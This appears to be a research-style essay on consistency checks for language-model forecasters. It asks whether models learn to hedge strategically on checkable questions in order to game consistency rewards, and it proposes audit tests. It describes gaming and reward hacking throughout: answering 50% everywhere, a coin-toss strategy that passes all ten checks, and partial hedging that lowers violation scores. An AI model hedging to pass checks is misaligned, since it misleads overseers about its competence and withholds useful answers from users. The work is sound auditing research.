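# Hedging that follows exposure to consistency checks rather than question difficulty

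## Consistency checks, hedged answers and the pattern that raises suspicion

A consistency check tests whether a model's answers to logically related questions fit together. It can be run without knowing the correct answer to any of the questions. Researchers apply such checks mostly to large language models, and mostly where correct answers are unavailable, such as forecasts about the 2030s or legal judgments that experts dispute. Developers can also reward a model during training for giving consistent answers. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) describes such a reward for models that judge a scenario against a set of rules.

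An answer like "it is unclear" rarely contradicts a model's other answers, so a model trained for consistency may learn to give it on the questions that trainers check, whether or not the model could have answered them. Its hedges would then cluster on checkable questions rather than hard ones. This pattern is suspicious, though it can also have innocent causes.

### Testing answers without labels

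Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, set out the framework that later work on forecasting has followed. It is meant for models that may outperform every human who could grade them. Nobody knows for certain the true evaluation of a hard chess position, but a beginner can see that a position and its mirror image (with the two sides swapped) should get the same evaluation.

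In general form, a model f receives questions x₁, x₂ and so on, and returns the answers f(x₁), f(x₂) and so on. A person looks for a relation P among the questions which guarantees that a second relation, Q, holds among their true answers. The model is consistent if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

Suppose P holds and the model's answers break Q. The true answers satisfy Q, so at least one of the model's answers is wrong, though we can't tell which from this alone. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, it must put Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or more. If it gives 40%, we know before the tournament that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

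A set of answers can satisfy Q even if every one of them is wrong, and Fluri and colleagues warn against trusting a model just because it passes simple checks.

Two of their checks matter most here, and the forecasting question "Will over half of the US Senate be women in 2035?" can illustrate both. The negation check pairs it with the question of whether women will make up half of the Senate or less. Exactly one of these outcomes will happen, so the two probabilities must sum to 1, and the size of a violation is the distance of the sum from 1. Answers of 10% and 90% pass. If the answers are 10% and 70%, the violation is 0.2, so at least one answer is off by 10 percentage points or more.

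The paraphrase check rewords the same question, for example as whether women will "occupy more than 50% of the seats" by 2035. The probabilities should match, and the violation is the largest gap between any two wordings. This pair also shows how a check can go slightly wrong, because "by 2035" might cover a majority won in 2033 and then lost, while the other wording, "in 2035", does not. Fluri and colleagues filtered their paraphrases by hand but acknowledged that a few might still describe different events.

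Terms and thresholds vary a good deal between papers. *Consistency in Language Models*, a review of the field by Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), calls the first property negational consistency and the second semantic consistency, and finds no standard way of assessing either.

The 2023 forecasting results are dated, but they show what the checks can catch. Fluri and colleagues took 175 pairs of a question and its negation, plus 104 questions with three paraphrases each, from Autocast, a dataset of forecasting questions. They counted a violation above 0.2 as strong. GPT-3.5-turbo strongly violated the negation check on 52.6% of pairs and the paraphrase check on 30.8% of questions. For GPT-4 the figures were 10.9% and 12.5%. Random variation explains only a small part of this, since strong violations appeared in about 6% of cases when the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo the identical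 question four times.

In their error analysis, many of GPT-3.5-turbo's largest negation violations arose because the model overlooked the word "not" or reported the probability of the original event when the question was about its opposite. A model that does this gives the same probability p to a question and its negation, so its violation is |2p − 1|. The violation is 0.8 at p = 10% but zero at p = 50%, so a model that hedges at 50% passes the check even when it misreads the question.

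Newer systems still fail consistency checks. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search and measured an average squared negation error of 0.047, which means its probabilities for a question and its negation typically missed a sum of 1 by around 0.2. However, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most of the models it evaluated on two simple consistency measures. Differences between the tests may explain some of the gap. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed outcomes of a single event, whereas Yuan and colleagues sent each related question to the forecaster separately.

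### What counts as a hedge

Linguists use "hedging" broadly. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, trace the term to work by George Lakoff in the 1970s and later work by Bruce Fraser, who described hedging as a way for speakers to signal how far they commit themselves to a statement. In that sense, "probably" is a hedge. Here the word has a narrower meaning. A hedge is an answer that does not commit: "it is unclear", an abstention, or a probability near 50%. A committed answer takes a side, so the model's other answers can contradict it. "Probably not" is committed, because a model that gives it to both the Senate question and its negation has contradicted itself.

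Word lists are the usual tool for finding hedges in prose, but they don't reliably separate answers that make a claim from answers that don't. The list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes both "probably" and "unclear", so it would group a cautious "no" with a non-answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) usefully separates expressions such as "I don't know" from safety refusals such as "I can't help", which also avoid contradiction but for an unrelated reason. However, its first list also contains "never existed" and "false premise", which are claims about the world that another answer can contradict. A better test is whether any answer to a related question could contradict the one being classified.

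Sorting probabilities requires a cut-off for "near 50%", and verbal hedges don't correspond precisely to one. When Terranova and colleagues had ten English speakers read expressions of confidence and mark the range of probabilities each conveyed, the average range was about 23 percentage points wide. A band from 45% to 55% will therefore not pick out the same answers as a list of noncommittal phrases. A forecast of 50% may also be exactly right, for example in an evenly balanced election.

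A model can pass both checks by answering 50% every time. If it gives 50% to a female majority in the Senate and 50% to its absence, the probabilities sum to 1, so the negation violation is zero. If it also gives 50% to every rewording, the paraphrase violation is zero. Yet these hedged forecasts give the reader almost no information. Women held 25 of the 100 seats in 2023, and Fluri and colleagues put the chance of a majority at around 10% in their worked answer to this question.

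A hedged answer in prose can also pass a consistency check. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) built logic questions that allow three answers: "Yes", "No" and "Cannot be determined". When they negate a question, the expected answer switches between "Yes" and "No", but "Cannot be determined" stays the same, so a model that gives that answer to both versions has not contradicted itself.

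Researchers who design these checks know about the loophole. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) noted that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes three of their ten checks, including negation and paraphrase. They expected that a forecaster would find it hard to pass a wide variety of checks without a coherent picture of the world. They also warned that a model trained on consistency could "Goodhart" the measure, raising its score without forecasting any better.

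A model can score better on consistency checks without hedging all the way to 50%. Yuan and colleagues note that language models tend to hedge their forecasts towards the middle, and they tried reversing this with a fixed formula that turns 40% into about 33% and 10% into about 2%. The squared negation error rose by 61%, so some of the forecaster's apparent consistency came from staying near the middle. But the sharper forecasts were also slightly less accurate, by 1.7% on the Brier score (the average squared distance between forecast and outcome), which suggests the caution was justified on the whole, whatever had produced it.

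### Exposure and difficulty

To tell whether a model hedges because it is unsure or because it has learned to avoid consistency checks, an auditor needs to know two things about each question. The first is its exposure, the probability that questions of that kind are checked for consistency during training.

Exposure depends on the training pipeline as well as on the question. The Senate question has a clean negation that software can write. In the system that Paleka and colleagues built for evaluation, a language model turns every base question into a question and its negation, and a second call rejects pairs that lack the intended logical relation. For checks that join two different base questions, the system keeps only the 200 most relevant of 2,000 candidate combinations per check. Coverage is also uneven in Yuan and colleagues' test set, where 1,587 questions yielded 1,581 candidate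 negations but only 404 candidate partitions, sets of outcomes of which exactly one must happen. In a training set built the same way, nearly every question would have a negation check, but only about a quarter would have a partition check.

Compare an open-ended question on the same subject: what will do most to slow the rise in the number of women in the Senate? No second question exists whose answer must be the opposite of this one. Putting "not" into an open-ended question does not produce one either. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, study prompts such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which Paris is a correct answer and so is every other city except Madrid. All that remains is the weak rule that the answer must change. (Even this rule catches a lot. The models they tested repeated their original, correct answer in 37% to 71%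 of cases.)

An open-ended question can still go through a paraphrase check, but a person or a program then has to judge whether two free-text answers agree, whereas two probabilities can be compared by subtraction. An open-ended question's exposure to consistency checks is therefore probably low, though not necessarily zero. Auditors outside the company that trained a model usually have to guess a question's exposure from its form.

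The second quantity is difficulty, meaning how likely a model of given ability is to answer the question wrongly when it commits to an answer. A result from Gu and Chen shows why the definition covers only committed answers. They gave GPT-5.4 a set of 250 questions about statements with "all" and "some". Without extended reasoning, the model answered 245 correctly and wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to the other five. With reasoning effort set to high, it wrongly gave that answer 119 times and got the other 131 questions right. Every committed answer was correct in both settings, so the questions appear to have become hard only if hedges are counted as errors.

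The model hedged heavily on these questions even though they were easy, which the researchers could see because they had labels. They leave the cause open, and nothing in the case suggests that training on consistency was responsible. The case does show that a current model can hedge on a large scale for reasons other than difficulty.

### Four kinds of question

There are two competing explanations for any hedge by the audited model. Hedging is honest if the model hedges because its own chance of being right is low, and strategic if it hedges because training rewarded it for passing consistency checks. The habit counts as strategic whether or not the model represents passing as a goal. Sorting questions by difficulty (low or high) and exposure to consistency checks (low or high) gives four cells.

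| Kind of question | Example | Honest hedging predicts | Strategic hedging predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, checkable | Is Madrid the capital of Spain? | Committed answers | Perhaps some needless hedges |
| Easy, not checkable | What is Madrid known for? | Committed answers | Committed answers |
| Hard, checkable | Will over half of the Senate be women in 2035? | Hedges | Hedges |
| Hard, not checkable | What will most slow the rise in women senators? | Hedges | Committed answers, many of them wrong |

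A hedge on the 2035 Senate forecast is therefore poor evidence for either explanation, since both predict it. Their predictions differ most clearly on hard questions that no one can easily check. A model that hedges honestly is as unsure about those questions as about the forecast, so it should hedge on them as often, while a model that hedges only because of the checks will tend to commit to an answer.

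Easy questions that can be checked for consistency are a less reliable test. A model that can reliably answer such a question will give consistent answers to it and its negation without hedging, so hedging does little to help it pass the check. It would hedge needlessly on these questions mainly if training had tied hedging to the form of the question rather than to the risk of contradiction.

A real model may well hedge both honestly and strategically, so the useful test is whether it hedges more often on checkable questions than on other questions of equal difficulty. Honest hedging alone predicts no difference, while strategic hedging predicts a higher rate on the checkable questions. The questions must be matched for difficulty because the checkable ones may also be harder. Yes-or-no questions about 2035, for example, are simple to negate but hard to answer, while many of the open-ended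 questions people ask chatbots are easy. On a mixture like that, even a perfectly honest model would hedge more on the checkable questions, and its raw counts would look as suspicious as those of a model that hedges strategically.

Two questions remain. If hedges do cluster where checks are likely, does that show that training optimized the model against the check? And how can anyone measure difficulty well enough to tell whether hedging follows the checks rather than difficulty? The audited model's stated confidence is unsuitable as a measure because a model that had learned to hedge on checkable questions would report low confidence on exactly those questions, making them look hard.

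## When a consistency reward makes hedging pay, and on which questions

A consistency reward favors hedging when a noncommittal answer passes the check and the model loses little by giving it. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) met a simple form of this problem in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, when they designed a training loss around the negation check.

### A loss that 50/50 could satisfy

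Burns, Ye and colleagues wanted to find out which statements a language model internally represents as true, without using labels. They took yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and turned each into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. Without changing the model, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to give each statement a probability of being true.

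Call the two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. The first part of the loss is the negation violation, squared:

L_consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]².

A probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement therefore gets a perfect score of zero. To rule this out, the researchers added a second term:

L_confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The confidence loss is small only if the probe gives at least one of the two statements a low probability. Compare a probe that hedges by outputting 0.5 and 0.5 with one that commits by outputting 0.9 and 0.2. The hedge's probabilities sum to 1, so its consistency loss is 0. The committed pair sums to 1.1, so its consistency loss is 0.01. But the committed pair's confidence loss is only 0.2² = 0.04, while the hedge's is 0.5² = 0.25. The total loss is 0.05 for the committed pair and 0.25 for the hedge, so training favors commitment once the confidence loss is included.

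The confidence term doesn't work alone either, because a probe could reduce it to zero by classifying both statements as false. Only the consistency term penalizes that.

With both terms in place, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. But swapping the probabilities for the true and false sides doesn't change the loss, so 0.2 and 0.9 score the same as 0.9 and 0.2. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) identifies other features inside language models that satisfy the same structure and are not knowledge, so ruling out 50/50 still leaves other ways to pass without knowing the answer.

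The confidence term would also be a poor choice for forecasting. Among pairs that sum to 1, the loss is highest at 50/50 and reaches zero only at complete certainty. That is reasonable for a question with a settled answer, such as one about cats, but it would push an honest forecast of 60% towards 100%. Developers who want calibrated forecasts need another way to penalize hedging, or checks that hedged answers fail.

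### Which checks a constant 50% passes

Substituting 0.5 into the conditions for Paleka and colleagues' ten checks shows that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes seven of them. Paleka and colleagues mention only three that such a forecaster passes. In the table, F(P) is the forecaster's probability for event P, and "Q given P" means the probability of Q assuming P happens.

| Check | Condition | With 50% everywhere | Result |
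|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Pass |
| Paraphrase (P and Q are equivalent) | F(P) = F(Q) | 0.5 = 0.5 | Pass |
| Consequence (P implies Q) | F(P) ≤ F(Q) | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Pass |
| AndOr | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 1 = 1 | Pass |
| And | max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P and Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q)) | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | Pass |
| Or | max(F(P), F(Q)) ≤ F(P or Q) ≤ min(1, F(P) + F(Q)) | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1 | Pass |
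| ExpEvidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25 | Pass |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q and not P) | 0.5 ≠ 1 | Fail |
| Cond | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 0.25 ≠ 0.5 | Fail |
| CondCond | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) | 0.125 ≠ 0.5 | Fail |

In an example of the Cond check, P is a female majority in the US Senate in 2035 and Q is a female majority in the House of Representatives. A forecaster that gives 50% to P, and 50% to Q if P happens, implies a 25% chance of both, so it is inconsistent if it answers 50% when asked about both directly. The partition check that Yuan and colleagues use also detects a constant 50%, because their partitions have at least three outcomes and the probabilities would sum to at least 1.5 instead of 1.

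Counting passes can mislead, though, because a forecaster that gives 0% to everything passes more checks than one that always answers 50%. It satisfies nine of the ten conditions and fails only negation. Whether a consistency reward favors hedging therefore depends a good deal on the mix of checks, and a mix dominated by negation checks favors it. A reward for paraphrase agreement alone doesn't favor hedges over any other fixed answer. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a model trained on such a reward ended up answering "Yes" to every question.

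A more careful hedger could pass all ten conditions. Suppose a forecaster treats every unrelated base question as an independent coin toss. It gives 50% to P and to Q, 25% to both happening, 75% to at least one happening, and 12.5% to three such events all happening. These numbers satisfy Cond, CondCond and But as well as the other seven conditions, but the forecaster has used only the logical form of the questions and no information about the world.

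Adding more checks of the same type can't close this gap. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) uses a theorem by Bruno de Finetti to propose a penalty that covers every implication of the probability axioms for a given set of answers. The penalty is zero if and only if the answers fit some probability distribution. So if the questions distinguish m possible states of the world, a model can give each state a probability of 1/m, add up the states in which each event happens, and receive no penalty. Andrews states explicitly that coherence is not enough for good behavior and that other training signals remain essential.

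Unlike a model that always answers 50%, a model using the coin-toss strategy has to recognize when a question is a conjunction. That may not be hard, since the combined question in an example from Paleka and colleagues begins "Will both of the following occur". The model then answers 25%, which is not a hedge by the definition used here because it leans clearly towards no. An auditor who counts answers near 50% would therefore find this model's hedges only on the simple questions.

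### Why moving part of the way pays

A model doesn't have to go all the way to 50% to benefit. Paleka and colleagues measure violations by treating the forecaster's probabilities as prices in a betting market, run by a market maker that adjusts its prices as people trade. When the prices contradict each other, a trader can place a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. The violation score V is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. For a question and its negation,

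V = −2 log[ √(F(P)(1 − F(not P))) + √((1 − F(P)) F(not P)) ],

where log is the natural logarithm. A pair fails the check if V is 0.01 or more.

If a forecaster gives 0.9 to an event and 0.3 to its negation, the square roots are √0.63 ≈ 0.794 and √0.03 ≈ 0.173, which sum to 0.967, so V is about 0.067. Moving both forecasts halfway to 50% gives 0.7 and 0.4. The square roots become √0.42 ≈ 0.648 and √0.12 ≈ 0.346, and V falls by a factor of six, to about 0.011. The pair still fails the check, but narrowly.

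The sum's distance from 1 halved, from 0.2 to 0.1, but the score fell much further because this metric penalizes the same gap more heavily when the forecasts are close to 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 sum to 1.1 and score about 0.010, while forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.9 and score about 0.057. Paleka and colleagues chose this property deliberately, and there is a good case for it, since the difference between 1% and 11% matters more to most decisions than the difference between 50% and 60%. But as a training reward, it would further reward a model with noisy forecasts for staying near 0.5.

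Simpler penalties also reward partial hedging. If a model keeps a fraction λ of each forecast's distance from 50%, the distance between a pair's sum and 1 shrinks to λ times its old value, whatever the forecasts were, and a squared penalty shrinks to λ² times its old value. A small move loses very little accuracy by comparison. When the true probability is p and the model reports q, its expected Brier score worsens by (q − p)². Moving a correct 80% forecast to 78% therefore adds only 0.0004, while the same proportional move on both questions of a pair cuts the squared violation by about 13%. Some hedging improves the combined score at any positive weight on consistency, provided that the forecasts were accurate on average but noisy enough to conflict.

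A model that can see both questions at once has a better way to fix the pair than hedging. In the example, the trader would make the largest guaranteed profit by moving the prices to about 82% and 18%, which are consistent and still far from 50%. Hedging is attractive mainly when a model answers each question separately and can't coordinate its answers.

### The hedging rule

The incentive can be written as a simple inequality. Let e be a question's exposure, v the chance that a committed answer violates the check if trainers run it, w the penalty for a violation, and c the reward that the model gives up by hedging. Assume for now that a hedge always passes. Committing then costs w·e·v in expected penalties and hedging costs c, so the model gains by hedging when

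w·e·v > c.

Suppose trainers check half of the checkable questions and none of the others, so e is 0.5 or 0. Let a committed answer violate the check 5% of the time on easy questions and 40% of the time on hard ones, and let hedging cost 0.1. (On questions that trainers never check, v is the rate at which violations would occur if they did.)

| Kind of question | e | v | w·e·v when w = 1 | w·e·v when w = 5 |
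|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, checkable | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025, commit | 0.125, hedge |
| Hard, checkable | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.200, hedge | 1.000, hedge |
| Easy, not checkable | 0 | 0.05 | 0, commit | 0, commit |
| Hard, not checkable | 0 | 0.40 | 0, commit | 0, commit |

With a penalty weight of 1, hedging increases the model's reward only on hard checkable questions. With a weight of 5, it does so on all checkable questions, including easy ones that the model would nearly always get right. The threshold for the easy questions is a weight of 4. Hedging doesn't increase the reward on unchecked questions at any weight, however hard they are.

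The violation rate v depends only partly on difficulty. Suppose a model answers a question and its negation separately, and gets each wrong with probability d, independently of the other. It contradicts itself when exactly one answer is wrong, so v = 2d(1 − d). The example's rates of 5% and 40% correspond to error rates of about 3% and 28%. The violation rate peaks at 50% when d is 0.5, then falls, because a model that is nearly always wrong is fairly consistent. Real errors are also unlikely to be independent. A model that has firmly learned a falsehood will give matching wrong answers to both versions, so hedging on that question won't increase its consistency reward. Strategic hedging should therefore appear on the questions a model answers inconsistently, which will only partly overlap with the questions it gets wrong.

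The rule gives the behavior that earns more reward, but training may not find it. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that a model already gives at least sometimes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) analyzes a reward for matching the most common of a model's own sampled answers, and proves that training drives the model towards whichever answer was most likely at the start, right or wrong. If that answer is "no", this reward will train the model to say "no" more often rather than hedge. A model that rarely hedges on some kind of question may never learn to do so, even if hedging would earn more reward.

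### What makes hedging costly

Much depends on c, which trainers partly control. In a recent study by Yuan and colleagues, the penalty for hedging differed between questions. They fine-tuned a small language model to revise a larger system's forecasts, using a loss with three terms of roughly equal weight: the Brier score, a penalty for inconsistency, and the squared distance from the larger system's original forecasts. Their training data mixed real forecasting questions with synthetic ones, such as negations, written by another model. They didn't directly observe outcomes for the synthetic questions, so they applied the Brier term only to the real ones. Forecasts on the synthetic questions were therefore fully subject to the consistency penalty but not directly penalized for inaccuracy.

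The third term discourages hedging on both kinds. For the earlier forecasts of 0.9 and 0.3, we can leave out the Brier term and weight the other two terms equally. Keeping both forecasts unchanged then gives a loss of 0.04, all from inconsistency. Moving both halfway to 50% gives a loss of 0.06, with 0.01 from inconsistency and 0.05 from the distance moved. Moving both all the way to 50% gives a loss of 0.20. The smallest loss, 0.013, comes from lowering both forecasts slightly, to about 0.83 and 0.23. The model therefore does best by reconciling its forecasts, which it can do because its prompt contains all the related questions and the reasoning behind each original forecast. But the term discourages only new hedging. If the original forecasts are already too close to 50%, it keeps the revised ones there.

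The results fit reconciliation better than hedging. Squared negation error fell by 89%, and the Brier score improved by 9.3%. James–Stein shrinkage, a standard statistical method that pulls a set of estimates closer together, improved the Brier score by only 0.9% and reduced partition violations by less than 3%. Removing the reasoning from the prompts reduced the accuracy gain to 2.7%, which suggests that the model used that reasoning to decide which of two conflicting forecasts to move. Another baseline, an off-the-shelf language model without this training, eliminated the measured violations but made the Brier score 4% worse.

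### Hedging below a confidence threshold

Honest hedging follows a different rule, in which exposure plays no part. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that most benchmarks encourage guessing because they give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer. They propose scoring rules built around a confidence threshold t. In one version, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right expects

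p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75 a mistake costs 3 points, so a model that is 80% likely to be right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer. With a threshold of 0.9 a mistake costs 9 points, the same model expects −1, and it should abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier preprint of this work, suggests stating the threshold in the prompt so that the model knows the stakes.

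Current models follow such instructions imperfectly. Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told them how abstentions would be scored. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Training models to respect a threshold has also proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which proposes a new method, reports that an earlier method failed to produce different behavior at different thresholds. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that badly designed rewards for stated confidence create an incentive to give up on selected questions.

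An honest hedger can therefore be badly calibrated, hedging too rarely, as these four models did, or too often. It still hedges the same amount on equally difficult questions, however exposed they are to consistency checks.

A real training process might well combine both incentives. If a model receives the threshold score and also pays an expected consistency penalty of w·e·v when it commits, it should answer only when

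p > t + (1 − t) × w·e·v.

The consistency penalty raises the threshold for answering questions that are exposed to checks. With t at 0.5 and a penalty weight of 1, the threshold in the example rises to 0.6 for hard checkable questions and stays at 0.5 for unchecked ones. When the model's chance of being right is below 0.5, it hedges on both kinds, so that hedging is not strategic. The checks change its behavior only between 0.5 and 0.6, where it answers unchecked questions but hedges on checkable ones that it is just as likely to get right.

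By the same formula, labels strongly discourage hedging on easy questions. If a model would get a question right 97% of the time, hedging gives up an expected score of 0.94. With the exposure and violation rate used above, the penalty weight would have to reach almost 38 before hedging earned more reward than answering. Needless hedging on easy questions is more likely where trainers have no labels, which is also where consistency checks are most useful. Without labels, hedging has to be discouraged by something weaker, such as human raters' dislike of non-answers.

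### Where strategic hedges should appear

If a model hedges more on harder checkable forecasts, auditors learn little about whether it is hedging honestly or to earn reward, because the hedging rule also predicts this pattern. When the penalty weight is 1, a model that responds perfectly to the reward hedges on hard checkable questions and answers easy ones, exactly as an honest model would.

Hard unchecked questions are still the more informative comparison. Needless hedges on easy checked questions would also suggest that the hedging isn't honest, but their absence is weak evidence because a moderate penalty for inconsistency doesn't produce them.

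The rule's predictions assume that the model can distinguish the four kinds of question. Suppose it can identify checkable questions by their form but can't distinguish the hard ones from the easy ones, and that half of them are hard. The average violation rate is then 22.5%, and with a penalty weight of 1 the expected penalty for committing is 0.5 × 0.225 = 0.1125. This is more than what the model loses by hedging, so its best policy is to hedge on every checkable question. A modest penalty can therefore cause needless hedging on easy questions if the model distinguishes poorly between easy and hard ones.

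The opposite failure is more troublesome for an auditor. Suppose the model can judge difficulty but can't tell which questions trainers will check, and half the questions of each difficulty are checkable, so average exposure is 0.25 at every difficulty. With a penalty weight of 2, the expected penalty is 0.2 on hard questions and 0.025 on easy ones, so the model hedges on all the hard questions and none of the easy ones. The consistency reward is the only reason for these hedges, which makes them strategic by the definitions used here, but no comparison of checkable with uncheckable questions would reveal this. A finding that hedges don't cluster on checkable questions is therefore evidence against only one form of strategic hedging.

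In practice, many checkable questions are easy to recognize. Paleka and colleagues' prompts ask for a probability between 0 and 1 and include a resolution date, which few questions from ordinary users do. If trainers used the same format, a model could learn to hedge in response to the format, and might give a definite answer when a user asks the same thing conversationally. Within a format, it is much harder for a model to distinguish the questions that will be checked. When software picks a few hundred question pairs out of thousands that look alike, the model can only respond to the group's average exposure. An auditor should therefore estimate exposure for each group of questions that a model could plausibly distinguish from others, rather than for individual questions.

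The type of check should also matter. The basic rule assumed that a hedge always passes, which is false for But, Cond and CondCond. If a hedge violates a check with probability h, the gain from hedging on that check is w·e·(v − h), and the gains from several checks add up. Suppose trainers test a hard question with the negation check half the time and with Cond the other half, and committed answers have a 40% chance of violating each. Per unit of penalty weight, hedging gains 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on negation. Answering 50% to everything always fails Cond, so hedging loses 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 there. The total is −0.1 per unit of penalty weight, so raising the weight increases the loss from hedging.

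Strategic hedges should therefore be more common on questions that trainers check mainly with negation and the other conditions that 50% satisfies, and less common on questions they check mainly with Cond, CondCond or But. If the hedging is honest, questions of equal difficulty should show no such difference. The prediction is strongest for the combined questions, where answering 50% to everything causes the contradiction. It is weaker for the simple questions that go into them, because a model that has learned the coin-toss strategy can pass by answering 50% to each part and 25% to the conjunction.

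## What hedged answers follow in released models

An auditor who finds a suspicious cluster of hedges needs to compare it with hedging in models that nobody suspects of gaming a check. Recent studies suggest that hedging in those models correlates only weakly with errors.

### How closely hedges follow errors

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked each question once in full and once with its subject removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They didn't ask the models to state their confidence. Two raters marked the answers against a key and sorted the wording into three levels: hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified (mostly plain statements, but also "likely") and assertive ("definitely").

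The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so a hedge was some evidence that an answer was wrong. But the models gave about three-quarters of their wrong answers without a hedge, with a range from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

Sadi and colleagues summarize this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has more cautious wording than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The models' wording scored 0.56. The hedging rates, 0.247 for wrong answers and 0.111 for right ones, explain why. If we only distinguish hedged from unhedged answers, about 70% of such pairs are ties, and the AUROC is 0.5 + (0.247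 − 0.111)/2, or about 0.57.

Removing the subject of a question made the models' answers wrong more often but barely changed their wording. The error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They named an assumed subject or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of their 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions.

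Many of these hedges count as committed answers under the narrower definition used here, because "I think it was the Apache" takes a side. The clearly noncommittal replies, in which a model asked for clarification or declined to answer, followed a different pattern. These models gave them mainly when the question lacked information, and hardly ever because they didn't know the answer. With complete questions, the models failed to attempt an answer on only 12 of 710 prompts, although they got 38.5% of the prompts wrong. Nine of those 12 prompts referred to answer options that the models had not seen. With incomplete questions, the models failed to attempt an answer on 33.7% of prompts.

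In some systems, hedges follow errors more closely. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a question-answering system for cases where a model's own knowledge may conflict with a supplied text. The version built on a Qwen model was right 79.9% of the time when it expressed confidence, 41.7% when it wrote something like "I believe", and 28.3% when it wrote "not sure" or "possibly". But 67% of its answers used none of these expressions, and only 58.7% of those were right.

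### Hedges and a model's own confidence

A model that hedges honestly can still make errors without hedging, because it may be confident and wrong. A fairer test of honesty compares the wording of an answer with the model's internal confidence. Researchers often estimate that confidence by sampling several answers to the same question and counting how many contradict the original.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for three small open models. On its scale, 1 means the wording matches internal confidence perfectly and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. The models scored 0.52 or 0.53, and asking them to express uncertainty raised the scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59. Fine-tuning them on their own answers, with hedges added to match how consistent those answers were, raised the scores to between 0.71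 and 0.79 with the better of two methods. Small models can evidently learn to match their hedges to their internal confidence, though their original training had not taught them to.

Models may hedge consistently but use the words differently from people. A model might write "perhaps" whenever it is 80% confident, which would mislead readers but could still inform an auditor. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each model and dataset, they calculated the average internal confidence behind each expression, then used these averages to predict the model's confidence when it used the same expressions again. Their predictions were off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset, and 0.12 to 0.29 on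 other datasets.

The models seemed to rank expressions in a similar order across datasets, largely because Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as an expression. When they removed it, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An auditor can therefore learn more from whether a model hedges than from whether it says "perhaps" or "possibly".

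Hedging is hard to compare between checkable questions and others because the two groups are often different tasks. If a model writes "perhaps" more often in yes-or-no forecasts than in open-ended answers, it may be less confident about the forecasts, or it may use the word at a different level of confidence there.

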